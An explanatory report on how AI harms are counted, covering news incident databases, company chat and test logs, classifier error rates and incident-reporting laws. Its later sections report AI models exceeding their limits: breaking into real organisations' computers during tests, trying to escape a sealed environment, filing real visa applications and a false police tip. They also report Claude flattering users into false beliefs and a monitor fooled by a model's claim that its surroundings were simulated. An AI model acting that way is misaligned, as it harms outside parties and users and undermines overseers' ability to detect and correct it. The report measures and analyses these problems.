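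Volunteers' time also affects the yearly totals. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than a fall in incidents. Reports surged in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Some of that surge came from real news about chatbots, but measuring it from 2022 exaggerates it because that year's count was artificially low.

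The AIID has tried to add information that journalists don't have by collecting official responses from the companies involved, but it still relies almost entirely on the press. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses by March 2025. Richards and colleagues judged that only five of them met the database's own definition, and none of the 163 appeared to have come directly from a company.

### Which risks the press covers

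Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured which AI risks journalists write about. They searched a database of world news for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. From those they could download, they used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles, from 157 outlets in 27 countries, that described a negative effect of AI. The model then sorted the effects into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

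| Risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Loss of control over AI, human extinction | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

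The risk categories ranked in a similar order in every region, but their proportions varied. Societal risks appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43.0% of Middle Eastern ones. Content safety was most prominent in the Middle East (15.6%) and least in Asia (6.2%). Outlets in Oceania gave the most space to legal and rights-related risks (38.3%), while European and Middle Eastern outlets gave the most to existential risks (9.0%).

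Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. Using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risks less (0.7% against 2.4%). The least politically biased outlets covered nearly every risk less than those at either end of the spectrum. Some of the finer breakdowns include too few articles to be reliable. For example, right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risks in 23.1% of their articles, which could mean three articles out of 13.

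Allaham and colleagues left half of their 12 risk categories out of the ranking, including the one for system failures and disruption of service, because GPT-4o classified them too poorly. The sample includes only English-language articles and none from Latin America. The researchers could not read roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected because of paywalls and dead links, so free news sites are overrepresented.

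*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a different list of risks to compare 12,385 articles from six countries. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 against human labels on this list, compared with 0.60 on the first study's list. Both studies searched the same news archive over the same period, so the second does not independently confirm the first, but it shows more clearly how the ranking depends on the country.

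| Risk | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

American and South African papers give the most coverage to AI's economic and environmental dangers. Papers in the other four countries give the most to malicious use, though in Britain the difference is tiny. A contributor to the AIID who reads mostly American news will therefore see a different mix of stories from one who reads mostly Australian news.

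Within the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. A count by category would group all the discrimination articles as the same kind of harm, although the two sides were often describing different victims. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

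Both studies measure what journalists discuss, including predictions. An article suggesting that AI may one day take accountants' jobs counts as much as one about an accountant who has already lost her job to it. The percentages therefore describe the stories available to the databases, not the incidents the databases contain.

OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups AIM's entries into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes are gaining share of coverage, some are losing it and others come and go. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer reports. If a monitor has 100 reports about privacy and 100 about deepfakes, and the deepfake reports double, privacy drops from a half to a third of the total even though the number of privacy reports stays the same.

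### Victims who never used the system

News databases are particularly useful for finding harm to people who never used the AI system involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined the AIID with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which AI that produces text, images, audio or video was at fault. It left out AIM because software compiles that database and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers read the incidents and recorded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong.

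Most of the incidents harmed someone other than the user. The most common cause, found in 198 of the 499, was malicious use, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes. Companies lost money to fraudsters who used deepfakes to impersonate their executives, and magazines closed their submission pages after receiving large numbers of machine-written stories. These victims may not have had an account with the AI company, in which case they couldn't have used a report button inside its app. When users were harmed, the most common cause was hallucination, in which a system states something false as fact.

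Journalists' preferences probably exaggerate this pattern. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports deepfake impersonations because a fake video of a politician is more newsworthy than a wrong answer about a tax form. The researchers also assumed that someone had been harmed when an article left this unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the advice had been wrong.

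Other analyses of incident data reach different results. Li and colleagues cite work by Velázquez and colleagues on 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which the vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Li and colleagues argue that generative AI does harm in a different way. They may be right, but the results also depend on who counts as a user. Richards and colleagues, who also covered all kinds of AI, recorded harm to users in only 35% of AIID incidents and harm to the general public in 39%, with some incidents in both groups. They had a separate category for people forced by circumstances to deal with an AI system, such as job applicants. Counting those applicants as users would give a higher figure from the same incidents.

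### Harms with no single event

AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. The AIID also requires an event, though not a sudden one. Both definitions exclude losses that build up gradually without a distinct event, however large they become, as when someone slowly loses the ability to write without a chatbot or an illustrator's commissions dwindle over three years.

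Environmental damage is an example of a harm that incident databases can miss. Li and colleagues found only three incidents out of 499 in which AI's use of electricity, water or other resources was part of the problem. Data centres use those resources every day, but a database of events has no way to record a slightly higher electricity bill in each of a million homes.

The OECD's definition is wider. It covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to harm directly or indirectly, so a slow harm could qualify. But AIM starts from clusters of articles about the same event, so it will only pick up a slow harm after something newsworthy happens, such as a lawsuit or a warning from a professional body. The entry will then carry the date of the news, which may be years after the harm began.

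The AIID's editors do make exceptions. Paeth and colleagues say they index some harms to society as a whole, for example a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The database also has entries for long Russian disinformation campaigns that spanned several countries. As with the Dutch benefits scandal, each entry adds one to the total however many people the campaign reached.

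Incident counts can understate frequent small failures in the same way. If a chatbot used by millions rarely gives a harmful false answer, thousands of people may still receive one. The AIID's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident when the system, the cause and the harm are much the same. That keeps the database readable, but someone who counts only incidents will count thousands of repeats as a single failure.

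Leaving out slow harms also affects the finding that most victims of generative AI are not its users. Li and colleagues note that users may bear much of the slow harm, including addiction, isolation and weaker critical thinking. If the databases could record those harms, users might make up a much larger share of victims.

### Rising interest and growing familiarity

The databases' counts depend on news coverage, which increases with interest in AI and decreases as a kind of incident becomes familiar. The first lawyer to cite court cases invented by a chatbot can make headlines around the world, but the hundredth may get only a paragraph in a legal newsletter.

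Both effects can occur in the same year for different harms. Chen and colleagues, three business students, used software to group AIID reports by topic. They found that robots and self-driving cars dominated coverage from 2015 to 2018. Reports about cars then kept growing, while reports about robots fell sharply. By 2019 more attention was going to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing, and from 2023 it went to generative AI. Reports about robots may have fallen because journalists lost interest, because robots had fewer accidents, or because the AIID's contributors moved on to other subjects.

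*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 insurance paper that suggests familiarity is probably the stronger effect, reports that the AIID's yearly count of incidents involving generative or other advanced AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, companies' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so the number of recorded incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level.

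If spending is a fair measure of exposure, that 8.7% is the combined change in the harm rate and the inclusion probability:

change in harm rate × change in inclusion probability = 0.087

The harm rate per dollar spent fell by 91% if journalists and volunteers were as likely to record a given harm in 2025 as in 2023. If rising interest made them twice as likely to record it, the rate fell by 96%. If familiarity made them only a quarter as likely, it fell by 65%. The rate would not have fallen at all if they had become about one-eleventh as likely to record a harm. That seems too large a drop for two years, so AI probably did become less harmful per dollar spent, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the likelihood of recording a harm changed, which the paper did not measure.

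Company spending is a doubtful measure of exposure because most of the incidents involve consumers. The paper also compares a broader index of AI use, which grew 19-fold, with an index of incidents drawn from the AIID, lawsuits and company disclosures. Incidents per unit of use fell to about 20% of their 2023 level, or 31% without the AIID, so the decline doesn't depend on newspapers alone.

Lawsuits offer a rough check on whether the AIID is missing a growing share of incidents. Suits involving generative or advanced AI roughly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the AIID's count only doubled. Journalists losing interest in routine failures could explain the gap, because victims can sue without press coverage. But this evidence is weak, because lawyers may have become better at bringing such cases, and some of the suits are copyright claims by newspapers, which involve a different kind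 of harm from most incidents in the AIID.

### How far the count is a lower bound

Mengesha and colleagues defend news databases because they cover many types of harm and describe individual cases in detail. For example, a researcher who wants to know how voice-cloning scams work can read about dozens of victims and then design a better survey. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the databases give a rough lower bound for most harms, which is true if the cases counted are genuine and distinct.

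But a database counts entries, not cases. The relation between the two is:

entries = real cases × inclusion probability × entries per recorded case

The number of entries is a lower bound only if the last two factors multiply to less than one, which means the database must have more missing cases than duplicate entries.

AIM's duplicates can make this condition hard to meet. In a search for 2025 cases linking American chatbots to self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives, or about one case for every 26 entries. The raw count of 77 would be a valid lower bound only if AIM had picked up fewer than 4% of the real cases. Coverage that low is easy to believe for harmful conversations, which nearly always stay private, but less certain for deaths that lead to lawsuits, which the press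 follows closely.

AIID entries are more likely to undercount the people harmed. One entry covers a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, and the Westfield entry covers more than 30 girls, if the student's account is right. The number of entries is therefore usually a safe minimum for the number of people harmed. Adding up the victims in each entry can produce a less reliable minimum, because composite narratives can inflate the sum, as they did in the count of self-harm conversations.

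Removing duplicates and composite narratives makes the lower bound much more reliable, but it takes work. AIM has no bulk download, so Mengesha and colleagues had to export results in batches of up to 100 and join the files.

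## Company logs of real conversations and agent runs

Some entries in the news databases originated in a company's logs. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for 2025 cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 12. One came from an OpenAI statement about how many of its users were affected. OpenAI keeps the conversations, so it could work out a number that no journalist could have.

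Nobody can read hundreds of millions of chats, so companies review them almost entirely with software. Any harm count from a log depends on which chats the software processed, what its makers set it to detect, and how often it was wrong.

### From a log to a count

The company first decides which traffic to examine, usually consumer chats. Some business customers' contracts require the AI company to delete their text quickly or forbid it from studying that text, so harms from a therapy app built on the same model may not be counted.

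Privacy rules also limit what researchers can do with the chats they have. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude but could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. If dependence builds up over forty short chats, each one may look harmless.

Conversations can also go unmonitored by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the recording of flags from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected the chats of about 50,000 people who had access to Claude through platforms for collecting human feedback. A count of flags for that year would show none from those 133 million exchanges, whether or not anyone had misused the model.

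Next, a classifier, often a language model with written instructions, labels each chat. A flag does not confirm a problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flagged action needs review and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

False flags matter most when the harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of chats are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million chats, that gives:

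| | Harmful chats | Harmless chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct. A company that published its number of flags as the number of harmful chats would overstate the number of harmful chats elevenfold, even with a classifier that most people would call accurate.

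If the company knows both error rates, it can work back to the truth:

true rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If 0.1% of chats are harmful, a classifier that flags 90% of harmful chats and 1% of harmless ones will flag 1.089% of all chats. The company can work back to the harm rate by calculating (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which gives 0.1%. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either can greatly change the estimate. If the classifier actually flags 1.1% of harmless chats and the company assumes 1%, it will estimate a harm rate of 0.21%, about double the true one. If the actual figure is 0.9%, the estimate will be negative.

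It is safer to have people read a random sample of the flagged chats. In a sample of 500, they would find about 41 harmful ones, which implies between 650 and 1,200 among all 10,890 flags. This corrects for the false alarms but not for the 100 harmful chats that the classifier missed. Only about one in 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged chats is harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would most likely find none. Companies can therefore learn how often their flags are wrong with far less reading than they would need to learn what they are missing.

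Many companies run a second classifier over the flagged chats. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would keep 810 harmful chats and 100 harmless ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the mistakes are related. For example, if one language model wrongly flags a crime writer's draft, another probably will too.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

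OpenAI published the best-known figure from a chatbot's logs in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users, which would make that about 1.2 million people a week.

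To measure this, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and used an automated system to look for those signs in ChatGPT traffic. It published similar estimates for two other problems:

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
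| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would count some people more than once. In the top row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI was fairly open about the weaknesses. It called this an initial analysis, warned that the numbers could change materially, and said that small differences in method have a large effect when events are this rare. A footnote adds that the company has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, as the table of flags above also shows. The post doesn't give the system's error rates or explain how OpenAI corrected for them. If the 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged, a system that wrongly flagged one harmless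 user in 1,000 would account for two-thirds of it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI reported the uncorrected share, but outsiders can't check this from the post.

Converting a weekly share into a yearly one also requires knowing how many of the same people are counted in more than one week. The yearly figure would still be 0.15% if the same users showed these signs every week, but nearly 8% if different users did each week.

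The 0.15% figure measures how many users are in distress, not how many ChatGPT harms. People in a crisis talk to whatever is available, including ChatGPT, and some of these conversations may have helped them. Counting harms would require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65%, but it did not publish the rate before or after the update.

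In OpenAI's published tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model's replies met the standard 91% of the time, against 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to go badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate the number of bad conversations a week. Whether a reply meets the standard is also somewhat subjective, since clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

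The estimate is now more than a year old. OpenAI has said that later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing. If it later publishes a lower number, readers should ask whether it also applied the new method to the 2025 chats.

### Harmful conversations that users like

Sharma and colleagues studied how often a chatbot leads people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment, and it is less obvious than a mention of suicide. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

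A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, the ratings mostly cover the potential for disempowerment. A chat in which Claude confirms a user's suspicion that the government is plotting against them counts as severe whether or not the user comes to believe it.

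| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | 0.01–0.1% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |
| Evidence that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Evidence that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

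The 0.076% comes to about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations a day. That assumes people use it as they use Claude, where about 40% of conversations are about software development. Moderate or severe potential appeared in under 1% of those, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health. A chatbot that people use mainly for companionship would presumably have a higher rate. The mix of topics also affects trends. If a tenth of all traffic moved from programming to relationship advice, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.7 percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

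The classifiers were checked against human ratings, but the published result is hard to interpret. Over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level for every chat except the severe ones, so it would pass more than 99% of the time on randomly chosen chats. The test set may well have held a larger share of severe chats than a random sample would, but the 95% figure still doesn't measure how many of the chats labelled severe really were. The screening step also dropped slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

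Reading summaries of the flagged chats revealed one type of classifier error. The classifier was meant to flag users who treat Claude as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but it also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master.

The last two rows of the table come from conversations in which the user revealed the harm. Some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and that it hadn't sounded like them. Others reported ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators because of a belief Claude had endorsed. Most people in this second group still held the belief, much like the users in Morrin and colleagues' study who had lost insight into their illness. Sharma and colleagues regard both percentages as likely lower bounds, since many people never return to a chat to report what happened. That is probably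 right, although wrongly flagged conversations would inflate the percentages, and even a low rate of such errors could distort figures this small.

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate set of rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions.

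Claude seldom invented the false belief in these chats. More often, the user raised a suspicion and asked for confirmation, Claude emphatically agreed, and the user built on that answer. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" and is told they are completely right has no reason to press thumbs down.

Here, the chats rated thumbs down would contain a smaller proportion of harmful chats than the rated conversations as a whole. This is a worse problem for self-report than under-reporting, which would still let a company expect to find more harmful chats among its complaints than elsewhere. A company that used ratings to decide where to look would be looking in the wrong place, and one that trained its model to earn more thumbs up could make the problem worse.

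OpenAI searched millions of conversations and found that its models were about twice as likely to break its rules for their behaviour in chats where the user's mood deteriorated. Users' displeasure is a decent guide to faults that annoy them, such as a wrong answer or an ignored instruction. But users apparently couldn't perceive some of the violations that OpenAI's software detected.

Another objection is that the users' favorable ratings may be deserved. A person who asks Claude whether to leave a violent partner and gets a firm yes may have good reason to be grateful. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. The classifier also can't distinguish good advice that someone followed too readily from bad advice.

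The rated conversations also seemed to show the problem growing, particularly after May 2025. New versions of Claude came out around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Because ratings are voluntary, this trend has the same weakness as a rise in drug reports. The random sample avoids that weakness but covers only one week.

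### Bans, takedowns and a misread total

AI companies also publish how many accounts they have banned and how much material they have removed. These figures count the companies' actions. If a company doubles the size of its fraud team and bans twice as many accounts, the number of fraudsters may not have changed, just as more police searches can raise recorded drug offences. One fraudster may also hold ten of the banned accounts.

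A company's count of banned accounts doesn't distinguish between a scammer stopped before sending the first message and one stopped after 200 people had lost money. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened to each scammer's targets, which the company's logs usually don't record.

The clearest example of what can go wrong is the reporting of child sexual abuse material. US companies must report any they know of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies sent reports, and five of them supplied more than three-quarters of the total.

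Changes in the law can greatly affect these numbers. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, after Congress required companies to report it. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic picture of a crime that was already happening.

Reports linked to generative AI rose even faster, from 67,000 in all of 2024 to 485,000 in the first half of 2025. MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*, which gives these figures, describes them as reports of AI-generated material, but most were not. In January 2026 a Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), revealed that the "vast majority" of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models and found abuse images. Amazon removed the images before training.

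NCMEC's own figures for the full year confirm this, with further detail in NCMEC's *The work never stops*:

| Reports linked to generative AI, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports | 1.5 million |
| Amazon's finds in training data | Over 1.1 million |
| Offenders possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated material | Over 182,000 |
| Other finds in training data | Over 12,000 |

Companies that report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) tick a box if the report involves generative AI. This box caused confusion because, as the internet law research centre Stanford CIS points out, the same tick could mean a new AI-generated image, a typed request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* says that nearly 80% of first-half reports involved no AI-generated material. In a statement quoted in Engadget's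 *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information for anyone to act on its reports.

Reports rose 22-fold, from 67,000 to 1.5 million, but most of that rise came from one company's scan. If all 67,000 reports in 2024 concerned offenders using AI, reports of that kind rose 2.7-fold, to 182,000. If only some did, the rise was steeper. Either way, the problem was growing or companies were getting better at spotting it.

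The images Amazon found do show real children, so its reports aren't false, but the reports belong to a different category from the one people thought they were reading about. The count also made Amazon look like the centre of the problem because it had scanned its data, while a company that never looked would have added nothing to the total.

### Searching the records of test runs

Companies also keep logs of AI agents under test. These tests involve no customers, and the agents often run without the public version's safeguards, so a count of harms from these logs doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. In the summer of 2026, several companies learned that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during such tests. The way they found out shows how much a count depends on the search.

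On 21 July OpenAI disclosed an incident of this type. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began to search its own records two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, identified three incidents by the next day, and published them on 30 July. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed anything.

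The evidence had been in the logs for months, but nobody had looked at it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company watched some risky tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling usually finds common problems but can easily miss isolated ones, because a company that randomly samples 5% of its transcripts has only a 5% chance of reading any particular one.

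The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked the set that contained it. Staff found that set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic reported the incident on 9 September, by which time it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

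This search is far better than the first, but it depends on the reader's judgement. Finding all four known incidents again is a weak check, because a search that missed 30% of serious cases would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding all four. Anthropic also tested some newer monitors on the incidents. One type would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true.

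The measured rate of incidents depends heavily on the denominator. The three incidents published in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. By September, a fourth incident had brought the total to seven runs, but the wider search covered 481 million, so the rate was one in 69 million. It fell about three thousandfold because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because anything became that much safer.

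A much larger figure appeared on 26 September, when Madison Mills reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources' count combined internal tests with real use. It included failed attempts and some episodes from tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

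The counts of four and tens of thousands can both be correct, because Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while Mills's sources counted anything an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Low rates can also produce large counts when there are many runs. Mills cites a test in which the task could be solved only by leaving the sealed environment, and an Anthropic model tried to leave in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs, and her sources put the companies' test runs at hundreds of thousands or more.

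OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of the latest four, an automated grader assessed the model's work at the time but did not consistently treat its behaviour as a problem. In ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, an OpenAI spokesperson conceded that the field has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not want. Until it has one, comparing OpenAI's 19 incidents with Anthropic's four would mostly compare what the two companies consider worth publishing.

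These delays also distort trends. Most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened in May or June, but the company found or disclosed them months later. A chart by disclosure date would show a surge in late summer and autumn, while a chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in early summer and then a decline, some of which may only mean that recent cases haven't been found yet. Legal reporting duties don't remove the lag because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observes, they start only when a company knows about an incident.

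### Harm that never reaches the log

Logs work well for finding harm that shows in the text and fits a category someone has already defined. Those categories change. OpenAI announced only in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Harm that no particular wording reveals is much harder to search for. A lender's log would hold every refusal by the postcode model, but nothing in it would mark any of them as unfair.

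Company logs rarely show what happens after a conversation. When a suicidal user stops typing, the log looks the same whether they rang a friend, fell asleep or died. A person who follows bad medical advice and ends up in hospital may never mention it to the chatbot.

People who did not take part in a conversation appear in its log only as the user described them. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what was going on in other people's minds, and Claude sometimes called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. If the relationship then ended, the partner may have suffered more than the user, but a classifier would have no conversation from the partner to analyze.

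Finally, some AI use leaves no company log, because anyone with a good enough computer can download a model and run it without the developer seeing their requests. A fraudster whom OpenAI has banned could switch to one of these models, and OpenAI's logs would then show one fewer fraudster even though the fraud continued.

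## Incidents that companies disclose by law or by choice

In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Its task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form online and used that. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

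Companies keep most of their findings about AI harms private unless a law requires them to report or they expect to benefit from it. Each law also sets a reporting threshold, and harms below it may never enter an official record.

### What the laws require

The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that oblige some AI companies to report incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Applies from | Does the public see the report? |
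|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as credit scoring | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for grave disruption of infrastructure | December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products | No |
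| California, SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | No, only an anonymised yearly summary |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same events | 72 hours | January 2027 | No |

Article 73 covers the most kinds of business, but it has little effect yet because it depends on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which lawmakers postponed from August 2026.

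The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

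Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. Even officials may therefore lack a complete count. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents. Wei and Heim, however, include China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government. A tally of those reports would count content that Chinese law prohibits, which overlaps only partly with harm.

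These deadlines generally start only when a company learns of an incident, so they can allow long delays. Another Anthropic test model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A company could meet a 15-day deadline on that timeline, even though the police had had the false tip for more than two months.

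### Harms below every threshold

Most of the harms that users complain about would not qualify under any of these laws. If a caller with a cloned voice cheats someone out of $2,000, the loss is not serious harm to property in the European sense, and it is far below California's threshold of a billion dollars. Even if a million people each lost $500, the total would be half a billion dollars, still below that threshold and spread across a million separate incidents. Companies also would not have to report invented references, or a user's growing dependence on a chatbot if it stopped short of illness.

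A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could count as a serious incident in the EU, because the definition includes deaths that a system indirectly leads to. In California, a single such death would probably not count unless the developer had also lost control of the model. The credit model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes could qualify under Article 73, since credit scoring is a high-risk use and unlawful discrimination breaches fundamental rights. But the lender would first have to discover the discrimination, and the duty to report doesn't begin until December 2027.

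Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the European definition leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious. An official who had only the statutory reports would see a few disasters and break-ins and could easily infer that fraud and bad advice were minor problems.

### Open models and deployed agents

New York's law identifies a frontier model by the money and computing power used to train it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that these measures are a poor guide to the risk from AI agents. They would instead judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where a business deploys it and which tools it can use. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a stronger one that can only write text. Half of the agents people had downloaded by early 2026 were designed for unconstrained environments,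 and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Their other concern is open models, which people can download and use without leaving a company log. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. The developer of such a model would have nothing to report, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that use models.

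Disclosure by companies would work best for ordinary business failures. A firm whose AI agent pays the wrong supplier will usually notice and could file a report. Disclosure would be less useful for an AI-driven worm, whose operator does not intend to report it and whose victims may not know that AI was involved.

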